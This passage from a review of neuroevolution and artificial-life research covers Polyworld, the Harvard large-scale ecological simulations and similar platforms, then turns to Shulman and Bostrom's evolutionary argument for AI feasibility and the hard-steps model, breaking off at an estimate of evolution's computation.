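Yaeger needed a better way than watching to tell whether Polyworld's brains were becoming more sophisticated. In *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology* (2006), he and the neuroscientist Olaf Sporns used a measure that Sporns had helped develop for real brains. It is high when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

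The measure is based on entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a system's state. A neuron that is on half the time and off half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The complexity of a network X is

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ),

where H(X) is the entropy of the whole network, and H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains about neuron i when the states of all the others are known. Subtracting these terms removes whatever each neuron does independently of the rest.

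A network of three neurons, each on half the time, shows how this works. If they switch on and off independently, the network has 3 bits of entropy. Knowing two of the neurons doesn't help predict the third, so each of the three terms is 1 bit, and C = 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always do the same thing, the network has only two possible states and 1 bit of entropy. Any neuron can be predicted from the others, so the terms are zero and C = 1. If the first two are independent and the third is on only when exactly one of them is on, the network has 2 bits of entropy. Any two neurons determine the third, so the terms are again zero and C = 2. C is therefore higher in this mixed case than when the neurons are all independent or all identical.

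Yaeger and Sporns ran ten simulations of 10,000 time steps, each starting with 90 copies of one simple genome. This genome made the organisms tend to approach green and avoid red, but their descendants had to improve or die out. Over the runs, the number of neurons hardly changed, but connections became denser, learning rates rose steadily and complexity increased significantly. The researchers took the rising learning rates as a sign that evolution strongly favoured learning over inborn behaviour.

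But the brains began close to the minimum possible complexity, so even random changes would tend to make them more complex. The biologist John Maynard Smith had raised the same objection to the idea that evolution drives life towards complexity. Life began so simple that random changes could only make it more complex. The objection applies to the learning rates too, since Yaeger and Sporns had no comparison without selection.

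Survival was also not quite the only test in these runs. When the population reached its limit of 300, the program made room for each birth by killing the organism with the lowest score on a fitness function like the one from the start-up phase. Later experiments replaced this rule by making all activity use more energy as the world filled up and less as it emptied.

### Evolution with selection switched off

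In 2008, Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns made the missing comparison in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*. They called a trend driven if selection produces it and passive if it comes from random drift, and they ran every simulation twice to separate the two.

The first run was normal, and the program recorded the time of every birth and death. The second run began with the same organisms and had births and deaths at the same moments, but the program randomly chose the two parents for each birth and the organism that died at each death. The two populations therefore had the same size at every moment and about the same amount of mutation and crossover, but in the second, behaviour made no difference to reproduction. The experiment included ten such pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

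For roughly the first 4,000 steps, selection drove complexity up significantly faster than it grew without selection. The selected populations then levelled off, while the others kept drifting upwards and overtook them at about step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, the populations without selection were significantly more complex, averaging about 0.33 on the researchers' scale against 0.275 for the selected populations. Complexity in the populations without selection stopped growing only because their genes had become thoroughly random.

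Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, connects the levelling off in complexity with the organisms' behaviour. Food grew in two patches, 80% in one and 20% in the other. By about step 4,000, the selected organisms had mostly moved into the patches and divided themselves between the two roughly in proportion to the food, so few could have gained by switching patches. Their distribution changed little after step 7,000. An organism that stayed in a patch and frequently tried to eat and mate was doing well enough that most changes to its brain would have made it do worse, so selection now held complexity steady, whereas drift would have raised it.

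The energy demands of a large brain cannot explain this, because Yaeger had removed the energy penalty for neurons and connections in these runs. Selection still did not favour extra complexity once the organisms could cope. In three of the ten selected populations, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better way of life had appeared and spread. More populations might have done so in longer runs, which gives some support to the "longer" part of Yaeger's thought experiment. But these late rises only brought the three populations to about the level that drift had reached long before.

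### Harder tasks and integrated networks

Yaeger and his colleagues expected richer environments to produce more complex brains. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues tested a similar idea with far simpler creatures and an explicit fitness score. Each "animat" had two sensors, up to four internal elements and two motors, all either on or off. As blocks fell and drifted sideways, the animat had to move left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. Its fitness was the share of 128 blocks that it handled correctly. The researchers ran evolution 50 times on each of four tasks, for 60,000 generations per run.

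The tasks differed mainly in how much an animat had to remember. Its two sensors had a one-unit gap between them, so only a block at least three units wide could cover both. In Task 1, the animat could therefore tell the two block sizes apart from a single sensor reading, although it still needed some memory to work out which way a block was drifting. In Task 4, every block could cover both sensors, so the animat had to combine at least three successive readings to determine a block's size.

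Albantakis and colleagues measured integrated information (Φ), a quantity from a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how much cutting a network in two at its weakest point would change the cause-and-effect relations inside it. Φ is zero for networks whose signals flow only one way and for networks made of separate modules. The table gives the best scores of networks with and without integration.

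| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final score | Best without integration | Best with integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 83% | 96.1% | 100%, briefly, in one run |
| 4 | Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 80% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In Task 1, 13 runs ended with a perfect animat, and six of those animats had integrated networks. In Task 2, 16 of the 22 perfect animats had integrated networks, as did all eight animats in Task 4 that scored above 90%. Drift alone cannot explain this pattern, because mutation worked the same way in all four tasks.

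The animats' bodies mattered as well as the tasks. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, the animats could no longer tell a block's size at a glance, and integration rose to about the level of Task 4. The difficulty of an environment therefore depends on the senses of the organisms in it, and organisms may need more memory simply because they see less of their world.

These results depend on the animats' brains being tiny. With only four internal elements, an animat has to use the same element for several purposes, and feedback makes that possible. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network without any integration could in principle solve all of these tasks if it had enough elements and time. Polyworld's brains could have up to 217 neurons, so they may have been under much less pressure to reuse them.

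### Is neural complexity evidence of intelligence?

The organisms that evolved without selection in Polyworld ended up with the more complex brains, but they never learned to gather where the food was. Yaeger also tried selecting for complexity directly, by having the program ignore survival and breed the organisms with the highest C. Complexity reached about 0.9, roughly three times its level in the ordinary runs, but most of the organisms spun in tight circles and ignored food. Spinning probably gave them visual input that changed constantly but in an orderly way, which raises C. Behaviour became more varied later in the run, but the organisms still did not look for food.

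The same approach had worked in an experiment that Sporns and Max Lungarella published in 2006, in which a simulated robot arm evolved for complexity became as good at grasping a moving block as one evolved for grasping. Yaeger attributes the difference to the number of sources of orderly input. The block was the only one in the robot's world, so the robot had to follow it to get such input, whereas Polyworld had many.

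He concludes that complexity goes with useful behaviour only when natural selection has produced it. If so, a high score is not informative by itself, since a forager's brain and a spinner's brain can both score well. An observer would also need to know how the brain evolved or watch what the organism does, and watching the organism makes the score largely unnecessary. A very low score may still be informative, because a brain whose neurons all do the same thing, or all act independently, is unlikely to support much intelligence.

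*Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior* (Williams, 2019) offers better evidence that such measurements track something useful. Williams compared Polyworld populations with others that evolved without selection, examining several properties of their networks, including small-world wiring, in which neurons form tight clusters but signals need only a few steps to travel between clusters. These properties increased when successful survival strategies appeared, and they increased more in more difficult worlds.

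Williams defines intelligence as behaviour that helps an individual or species survive. By that definition, the joggers were intelligent in the one world where running straight ahead was enough to survive. Generality is a stricter standard. A network may become complex because a single job is complicated, as the animats' networks did when they had to remember falling blocks. Neither the animat study nor Yaeger's complexity measurements tested whether the evolved networks could learn a different job.

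Yaeger had thought of a more direct test in 1994. He hoped that someone would one day take an organism that had evolved all of Polyworld's survival skills, put it in a maze and try to condition it, as psychologists do with rats. Success would be modest compared with what a rat can do, but it would be evidence that the organism could learn in a world where it had not evolved.

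## Sixty thousand agents without a reward: the Harvard ecological simulations

Yaeger's large Polyworld simulations held about 300 organisms, and he could only guess what a much bigger world would produce. Three decades later, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) described populations of more than 60,000. The team, mostly from Harvard University, studied how the size of a world and the senses of its inhabitants affect what evolves when nobody sets a goal.

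### Water, energy and biomass

The world is a square grid of up to 1024 × 1024 cells, with a fixed landscape of land and sea. Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses water and energy. The water returns to the ground and flows downhill, but the energy is lost, and new energy grows slowly on any biomass lying in the open. Agents' bodies are made of biomass, and an agent must collect enough extra biomass for a child before it can reproduce. The total amount of biomass in the world never changes. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying stays in its cell.

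Each agent has its own neural network, with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights and biases. At every step the network chooses one of nine actions: rest, turn left, turn right, step forward, attack, eat one of the three resources, or reproduce. A child gets a copy of its single parent's network with a small random change to each weight. Nothing else alters the networks, so there is no crossover or learning, and agents receive no score. The networks have no memory, so an agent's choice depends only on what it senses at that moment.

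All agents sense their own age, health and supplies, and the resources in their own cell. In some experiments they can also use a compass to sense which way they are facing, or see a 7 × 7 patch of cells around them. A run lasts 2 million steps unless the population dies out first. Runs in the largest beach worlds took about ten hours each on one graphics processor.

### The beach

In one run on a 256 × 256 beach, the agents had neither compass nor sight. Within 5,000 steps, all the agents that started on land had died from lack of water, while those in the sea multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By step 50,000, these deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land, and the sea population was shrinking because too little biomass remained in the water to make new bodies. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass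 was on land, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

A run with compasses began the same way, but at around step 150,000 some agents started walking inland to eat biomass and then returning to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. By step 200,000 the miners had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run.

An agent without memory can make a round trip by using the level of its own supplies to determine which half of the trip it is on. A network that heads inland when it has plenty of water and towards the sea when it has little would make the trip, provided that it can get its heading from the compass. No individual has to discover where the sea is, because the sea has been in the same direction for all its ancestors and the inherited weights can store that direction.

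Bejjani and colleagues counted a run as mining if the biomass lying on land fell at least 10% below its highest level. They did four runs for each world size, with a starting population proportional to the world's area. The table shows how many of the four runs counted as mining.

| World | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
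| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Mining was more reliable in large worlds but cleared less of the land. The average drop in biomass was 82% in the two smallest worlds where mining occurred, 45% at 256 × 256 and 14% at 1024 × 1024, not far above the threshold. The drop was smaller in larger worlds partly because a trip of the same length reaches a smaller share of a deeper beach.

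### World size and the speed of discovery

To measure the effect of world size more precisely, Bejjani and colleagues ran 32 worlds of 512 × 512 and 64 worlds of 128 × 128, both with and without compasses. Their main text contradicts itself, reporting in one sentence that mining appeared sooner in smaller worlds and in the next that it appeared much sooner in larger ones. The statistical analysis in their appendix supports the second claim. At any given moment, a population that had not yet started mining was about six times as likely to start in the larger world as in the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). A compass multiplied the chance by about 35.

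In the four-run experiments, among runs with compasses that led to mining, it began on average at about step 56,000 in the largest worlds, 58,000 at both 512 × 512 and 128 × 128, and 40,000 in the smallest. The small worlds that succeeded were not slow, probably because many slower populations died out before they could start mining and so were left out of the average. The sixfold difference therefore reflects both how often populations discovered mining and how soon.

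To test whether a large world behaves differently from the average of many small ones, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area and number of starting agents into 4 large, 16 medium or 64 small beach worlds. When agents had compasses, all 4 large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones produced mining, but many of the small worlds never did or lost their populations. If size had only averaged out random fluctuations, mining should have appeared at about the same rate in all three sizes.

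The control does not rule out the simpler possibility that a larger world helps by providing more attempts and some protection against bad luck. Suppose agents would discover mining in only 30% of small worlds. A world 16 times as large has 16 chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. The successful agents can then spread along the shore and resettle places where others have died. Aaron Walsman, who led the project, gives a similar explanation in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute. He says a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

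Experiments with other network sizes fit this account. On 256 × 256 beaches, every population with very small networks (about 8,000 parameters) died out, as did half of those with large ones (about 78,000). On 512 × 512 beaches, populations of both kinds consistently survived and mined.

Since large worlds also had more agents, the main experiments cannot separate the effect of area from that of population size. Starting with more agents made no difference, because populations that began with 128 and with 8,192 agents soon reached similar sizes, set by the available resources. But when the researchers increased the initial biomass without enlarging the map, the peak population rose from about 1,600 to 5,400, and mining became more reliable. This suggests population size matters even when the area stays the same, although more biomass also makes survival easier.

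### Other coastlines

Populations were also simulated on four other maps, all 512 × 512. On an island, they mined in all four runs with compasses and in three of the four without. On an isthmus, they mined in all four runs with compasses and in one without. Beside a channel, they mined in three runs with compasses and none without, and around a lake, in two runs with compasses and two without. Across the four maps, populations died out in 3 of the 16 runs with compasses and in 12 of the 16 without.

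Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the island and isthmus were easier because an agent that keeps walking in one direction, east or west, always reaches water. At a channel or lake, the right direction depends on which side of the water the agent is on. An agent that remembered which way it had come could turn around and go back, but these agents had to rely on a fixed rule. The populations that succeeded at the channel may have done so by using only one bank.

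The same reasoning suggests turning the map around as an easy held-out test for the beach miners. An agent with an inborn rule such as "when thirsty, go west" would then presumably walk inland and die. Bejjani and colleagues did not test evolved agents on a different map, so their results do not show whether mining works outside the landscape where it evolved.

### What sight changed

In another set of experiments, the agents lived in an ocean world and could attack one another. All had compasses, and half of the populations could also see. In the 512 × 512 world, sighted agents spent 53% of their actions eating and 26% moving, compared with 40% and 42% for agents without sight. Sighted populations were also steadier and larger. They had about 1.3 times as many agents as sightless populations in the smallest world, and this ratio grew with the size of the world, reaching 2.8 in the largest.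 These results are good evidence that the sighted agents had evolved to find food by sight.

The evidence about hunting is weaker. Bejjani and colleagues report that sighted agents had a successful kill rate of about 75%, but this is the number of kills per attack. One attack kills every agent in a square of 3 × 3 cells, so the rate can exceed 100%, and it rises with crowding even if nobody aims. The numbers in parentheses in the table are rough estimates of the kills per unaimed attack if the agents were evenly spread, calculated as nine times the average number of agents per cell.

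| World | Average population, sighted | Average population, no sight | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, no sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 0.73 (0.54) | 0.24 (0.20) |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 0.75 (0.56) | 0.38 (0.25) |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 0.76 (0.58) | 0.69 (0.34) |
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 0.78 (0.60) | 0.85 (0.47) |

Sighted agents did only about a third better than the unaimed figure, and much of their lead over sightless agents in the large worlds could come from their denser populations. Bejjani and colleagues point out another confound, which is that sightless agents sometimes gathered in tight clusters, where almost any attack kills another agent, while sighted agents almost never did. If sighted agents were avoiding one another, their aim was better than this comparison suggests. In the 512 × 512 world, attacks made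 up 1.5% of sighted agents' actions and 4.5% of sightless agents' actions, as one would expect if sighted agents wait until there is something to hit.

Seeing farther helped the agents only up to a view of 7 × 7 cells. With 9 × 9, the average population was practically the same. Bejjani and colleagues think this is because the agents have no memory, so something at the edge of view seldom changes what they should do next.

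### What more of the same world could add

Agents with fixed weights and no memory cannot learn a new task within a lifetime. Experience changes an agent's position, health and supplies, but not how it responds to them. Memory could not have evolved in this system even at a much larger scale, because mutation altered only the weights of a network without recurrent connections.

If the researchers added recurrent connections and a single rare mutation could then make memory useful, a larger population would be more likely to produce that mutation. If it occurred once in 10 million births, a world with 1 million births would have about a 10% chance of producing it, and a world with 16 million births about an 80% chance. But if storing information and using it required two such mutations in the same birth, the odds would be one in 10¹⁴ per birth, and even 16 million births would almost certainly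 not produce both. The odds would be better if the first mutation were harmless and could persist until the second occurred, and a large population would help in that case too.

Even then, memory would spread only if it helped agents survive and reproduce. An inborn rule and a compass are enough on the beach, but memory might save lives at the lake and the channel, so those maps seem better places to look for it. Learning is less useful on any of these maps because the coastline never changes.

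The agents do change their world by moving biomass around. On one 1024 × 1024 beach, biomass piled up again at both ends after the first round of mining, and local populations resumed mining. This situation was new to the agents living there, but they could handle it with the old behaviour. Worlds of 1024 × 1024, with 16 times the area of 256 × 256 worlds, had steadier populations and more varied local patterns, but Bejjani and colleagues report no new kind of ability.

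John's article describes plans to spread a single world over several processors. Walsman hopes larger simulations will produce behaviour like an octopus's or a bird's, but he says nobody yet knows whether this would take a huge world or a small, well-designed one. The results so far suggest that scale makes a useful behaviour more likely to appear and last, while the design of the world and the networks determines which behaviours are useful and possible. An experiment on memory or learning would therefore need a different design before more agents could help.

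### Two forerunners with memory

Two earlier systems had recurrent networks but much smaller populations. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier removed both the fitness function and the usual reset of the world between generations. At most 1,000 agents lived on a grid of 400 × 200 cells. Each agent had 2,445 parameters and a very small memory. An agent reproduced if it kept its energy up for long enough, and died if it stayed hungry too long or grew too old. Food grew mainly next to other food, so agents that ate everything in one place destroyed their own supply.

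Three of the five populations collapsed. In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed in most detail, two strategies had appeared by about step 200,000 and then coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they found, while others stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread. The population kept rising and falling with the food supply, but the researchers describe no further strategies of comparable importance.

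They then did something that the Harvard team did not, and moved evolved agents to small "lab" worlds. Each of 50 agents was alone with a small, medium or large amount of food that did not regrow. Hamon and colleagues divided the time into periods of 20 steps and measured greediness as

G = (periods in which the agent ate) / (periods in which it could see food).

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly greedier when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. The other 41 showed no such adjustment. Restraint around plentiful food made sense in the evolving world because dense patches regrew faster. Nothing regrew in the lab, so these agents were carrying over behavior from the world they evolved in. Hamon and colleagues interpret the nine as adapting within their lifetimes, but a fixed reflex to the amount of food in view could produce the same behavior. The researchers leave the contribution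 of memory to future work. Running the same test with memory disabled would help distinguish these explanations.

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used up to 256 agents with larger memories. The agents could also exchange messages, make the ground more fertile and reprogram robots that needed no energy. Lu and colleagues proved that the robots could in principle carry out any computation, given an unlimited world. To show what the robots could do, they also programmed some by hand to patrol, carry agents and improve land.

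The agents evolved much simpler behaviour than this setup allowed. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents formed a diagonal strip of fertile ground and travelled along it. The robots also moved along the strip and helped produce food. Energy use rose sharply, then fell after the strip collapsed. Runs with 256 agents went through repeated booms and declines as the main food source ran out. Agents in smaller populations gradually became more sensitive to messages, but with 256 agents this sensitivity stayed near zero. Lu and colleagues warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions.

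JaxLife shows that what is possible in a simulated world doesn't reliably predict what will evolve there. The robots could have done arithmetic, but agents that grew food left more descendants without needing it. The runs lasted only 65,536 steps, though, so the agents might have evolved further in longer runs.

### Genesis: removing the score in steps

Two papers from July 2026 describe Genesis, a platform for testing whether evolution continues after the reward is removed. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) placed 512 agents in a field of reacting chemicals and gradually reduced a reward for gathering energy to zero. Afterwards, genomes still had to stay within a limit on the resources they needed to run. The program adjusted this limit to keep 70 to 90% of the population viable, and also pruned dominant lineages and brought back old genomes when diversity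 fell.

Seven of 12 runs stayed active, which Sharma (2026) defines in *Genesis* as at least 10% of genetic changes typically lasting more than 500 generations. But in all seven, behaviour stopped becoming more complex, as measured by how hard it was to compress a record of it. Without either the adjustable limit or the diversity system, more than 90% of runs failed.

It is debatable whether the program really did away with fitness. According to the platform paper, it chose survivors by comparing agents on energy efficiency, resource gathering and the stability of their interactions. It didn't combine these into a single score, but an agent that gathered more still had an advantage because the experimenter had listed gathering as a criterion. In the Harvard world, gathering helped only because agents needed the resources.

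Sharma next tested whether complexity would rise if agents could alter their surroundings by releasing a lasting chemical. In ten control runs, agents spent energy on the release, but no chemical entered the environment. After 50,000 generations per run, complexity had not grown with or without the chemical. The control is careful, but Sharma lists the agents' inputs as two other chemicals and their own energy. If agents could not sense the released chemical, they had little chance to respond to it.

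A later version also evolved the environments and let the networks grow, using NEAT's species to protect them. In one run, the networks grew from about 52 to 467 neurons over 5,000 generations, and their behaviour became more varied and more energy-efficient. When Sharma limited the networks to 52 neurons, progress stopped after 1,200 generations. The large network's performance held up when 80% of its connections were removed but collapsed at 90%. Sharma takes this as evidence that the work was spread throughout the network, but the result also means that most connections were unnecessary for the test.

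Novelty therefore stopped in the first two experiments. It may have continued in the third, but the validation tests for that experiment used a single run. In the platform paper, Sharma reports that no experiment has yet met the project's standard for open-ended growth, which is a continuing rise in behavioural complexity.

### Neuroevolution Arena: learning in an ecology

In the August preprint *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) varied whether agents learned during their lifetimes. Up to 10,000 cells, each with its own network, competed for space and energy on a 100 × 100 grid. In some populations, only evolution changed the networks. In others, reinforcement learning changed all the layers or all but the first, while cells continued to reproduce and die. Ge and Cheng ran each arrangement three times with a small network and three times with a large one, for 50,000 generations per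 run.

With small networks, populations that also learned scored about 335,000 and 299,000 on a measure combining lifespan, offspring and energy, while evolution-only populations scored 150,000. Ge and Cheng then took one of the best networks from each run, switched off all learning and mutation, and let copies of different networks compete for territory. The small evolution-only networks did best in this test, winning 11 of 15 comparisons. The large evolution-only networks won only 2 of 15, so evolution without learning was not better in general. The same condition won all three runs in only 4 of the 15 pairings.

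A resilience test required a population to grow back to 5,000 cells within 1,000 steps after 97% of it was removed. None of the 54 trials succeeded, so the test was too hard to distinguish between the networks.

The contests show that agents that score higher during evolution do not always do better against new opponents. They are weak evidence about the value of learning, because the learners could not learn while competing. The learners also had a reward, since Ge and Cheng made reproducing and winning fights strengthen the choices that led to them. Ge and Cheng tested finished networks and did not track whether new behaviours kept appearing. They propose that future work measure how agents adapt during the contests.

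## Biological evolution as evidence that the route can work

None of these simulations has produced the general ability of a crow, let alone a person. The best reason to think some simulation could is that natural selection has already produced human intelligence, which is also the reason behind Clune's plan.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was an early proponent of this argument. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He also estimated that the largest nervous systems doubled in mass only about every 15 million years, while machines were growing more complex some 10 million times as fast. In 2010, David Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably produce it too, before long.

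Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument, which share two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.

One version adds that computers will soon be able to run as much evolutionary search as nature needed, so evolving networks on them would produce human-level intelligence. The other adds that whatever is not extremely hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers either, so engineers will succeed by some method. Only the first version directly supports neuroevolution, but both depend on the second premise, which is much less secure than it looks.

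### Two universes that look the same from inside

In a thought experiment, two universes each have a trillion planets with life. Intelligence evolves on half of these planets in the first universe and on only one in the second. Biologists in either universe will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. They therefore can't tell from their own existence which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that arises because someone had to be there to observe it.

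In the first universe, a faithful simulation of a living planet would produce human-level intelligence about half the time. In the second, an experimenter would need to run about a trillion simulations to expect one success. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case, in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops human-level intelligence.

Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without any animals that navigate by sound, so finding such animals here is evidence that sonar isn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here isn't evidence in the same way, because people could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence did.

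### How to reason about one's own existence

How much the selection effect matters depends on an unresolved philosophical question. Two rules compete:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of all the observers of your kind who actually exist.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA): in addition, favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the rules with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people after tails, so under SSA heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, you start out favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels this, so heads and tails are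 equally likely.

In both universes, every evolved intelligent being lives where intelligence evolved. So if the observers of your kind are all evolved intelligent beings, your existence favours neither universe under SSA. Under SIA, it favours the first by about 500 billion to one, if each civilisation has the same number of people.

This rule would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it is suspiciously powerful. If the odds of intelligence evolving were thought to be one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the rule would outweigh practically any biological evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it would also make you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you had given that any chance at all beforehand.

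SIA favours easier evolution only up to a point. Advanced civilisations might simulate enormous numbers of observers. Once enough civilisations existed to use most of the available resources this way, further ones would add few observers. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system and still be consistent with SIA. Anyone who rejects SIA has to argue from features of Earth's history that observers were not bound to find.

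### Octopuses, crows and elephants

One such feature is convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar abilities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

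Human observers could exist even if no other intelligent animals had evolved. If getting from a worm's brain to a brain like a crow's took one-in-a-trillion luck, people would expect to find that it had happened only once, in their own ancestry. It happened several times, which is good evidence that this part of the route isn't extremely hard.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes these animals as unbiased evidence, but they are unbiased only about what evolved after their lineages separated. They all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and that ancestor may have been exceptionally lucky. Such luck could be easy to miss. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. Something equally obscure in early nervous systems might have made later intelligence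 possible.

A simulation can avoid some of the luck that biological evolution needed because researchers supply the neurons. NEAT, for example, could start connecting inputs to outputs without first evolving cells. But artificial neurons may lack some important property of real ones.

Convergence is also weak evidence about how far crow intelligence is from human intelligence. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. Human-level intelligence appeared only once, as far as anyone knows. That may mean it is improbable, or that the first species to reach it prevents others from doing so. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes how strongly a niche selects for a trait from how many species the niche can support. A niche with room for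 only one technological species would produce only one, however strong the selection.

### What the timing shows

The other evidence comes from dates. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983 that the evolution of observers required a few "hard steps", each of which would take much longer on average than a planet stays habitable, so most planets would never complete them all.

Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks by trial and error. Five locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but each person has only one hour for all five, and you hear only from those who open them all in time. For these people, the two easy locks open quickly, but the other three take about equally long. If a lock has a small constant chance r of opening per hour, the chance that it has opened by time t is about r·t. Among the successes, r cancels out, so the opening times have the same distribution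 whether the lock normally takes ten hours or a million years.

We can therefore use the dates to limit how many hard steps there were, but not to tell how hard each one was. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion, so people appeared roughly 80% of the way through. Intelligence appears this early on a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the planets where it evolves at all.

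| Hard steps | Share of successful planets with intelligence this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.00000002% |

Earth is therefore unsurprising if evolution needed only a few hard steps, but very strange if it needed a hundred. Carter later argued for a small number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Luck can't have helped evolution at every stage, so ordinary selection must have been enough between the hard steps.

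The same reasoning applies to recent evolution. Suppose there were seven hard steps, and the last was human intelligence. The chance that any of the other six also fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step.

A single improbable step could be enough to defeat the argument, though. *Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes that an apelike ancestor acquired a very improbable mental component by luck, after which ordinary selection quickly adapted the rest of the brain to it. The timing of evolution doesn't rule this out, and neither does the intelligence of crows and octopuses. But the proposal rests on a loose analogy with problems that computers cannot solve efficiently, so there is little reason to believe it.

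The dates are also some evidence against the evolutionary argument. Carter saw no reason for the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early in Earth's history, but they didn't. He concluded that the typical time is probably much longer than the Sun's lifetime, which would make intelligence rare.

### Were there any hard steps?

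This conclusion assumes that nothing else delayed evolution. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue that Earth's environment did. They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, which fits Carter's model quite well. But Mills and colleagues propose that each new form of life appeared when the environment became suitable for it. Animals, for example, could not appear until there was enough oxygen.

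A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more often. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by taking in bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But the amoeba *Paulinella* did something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know they had existed.

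In other cases, the first organisms to evolve a trait may have prevented others from evolving it again. A new kind of organism can occupy all the available space or destroy the conditions in which it arose, as early life did when it filled the air with oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have driven other candidates for human-like intelligence to extinction.

They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and it still has defenders. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* argues that the model is the simplest explanation of why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations. If intelligence is common, the lack of signs needs another explanation.

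If the delays were environmental, an experimenter can skip them in a simulation by providing suitable conditions from the start. If they were due to improbable steps, faster computers only allow more attempts, and *Evolution in the Multiverse* suggests that artificial life may have hard steps of its own. The biological record makes it less likely that evolving intelligence was extremely difficult after the first nervous systems appeared, but it doesn't settle how difficult the human stage or the origin of those nervous systems was. Shulman and Bostrom seem right that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", although without SIA these effects weaken it considerably.

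### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution wasn't lucky, repeating it might take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom counted only the activity of nervous systems, because engineers don't have to reinvent cells or metabolism. They made the estimate in four steps:

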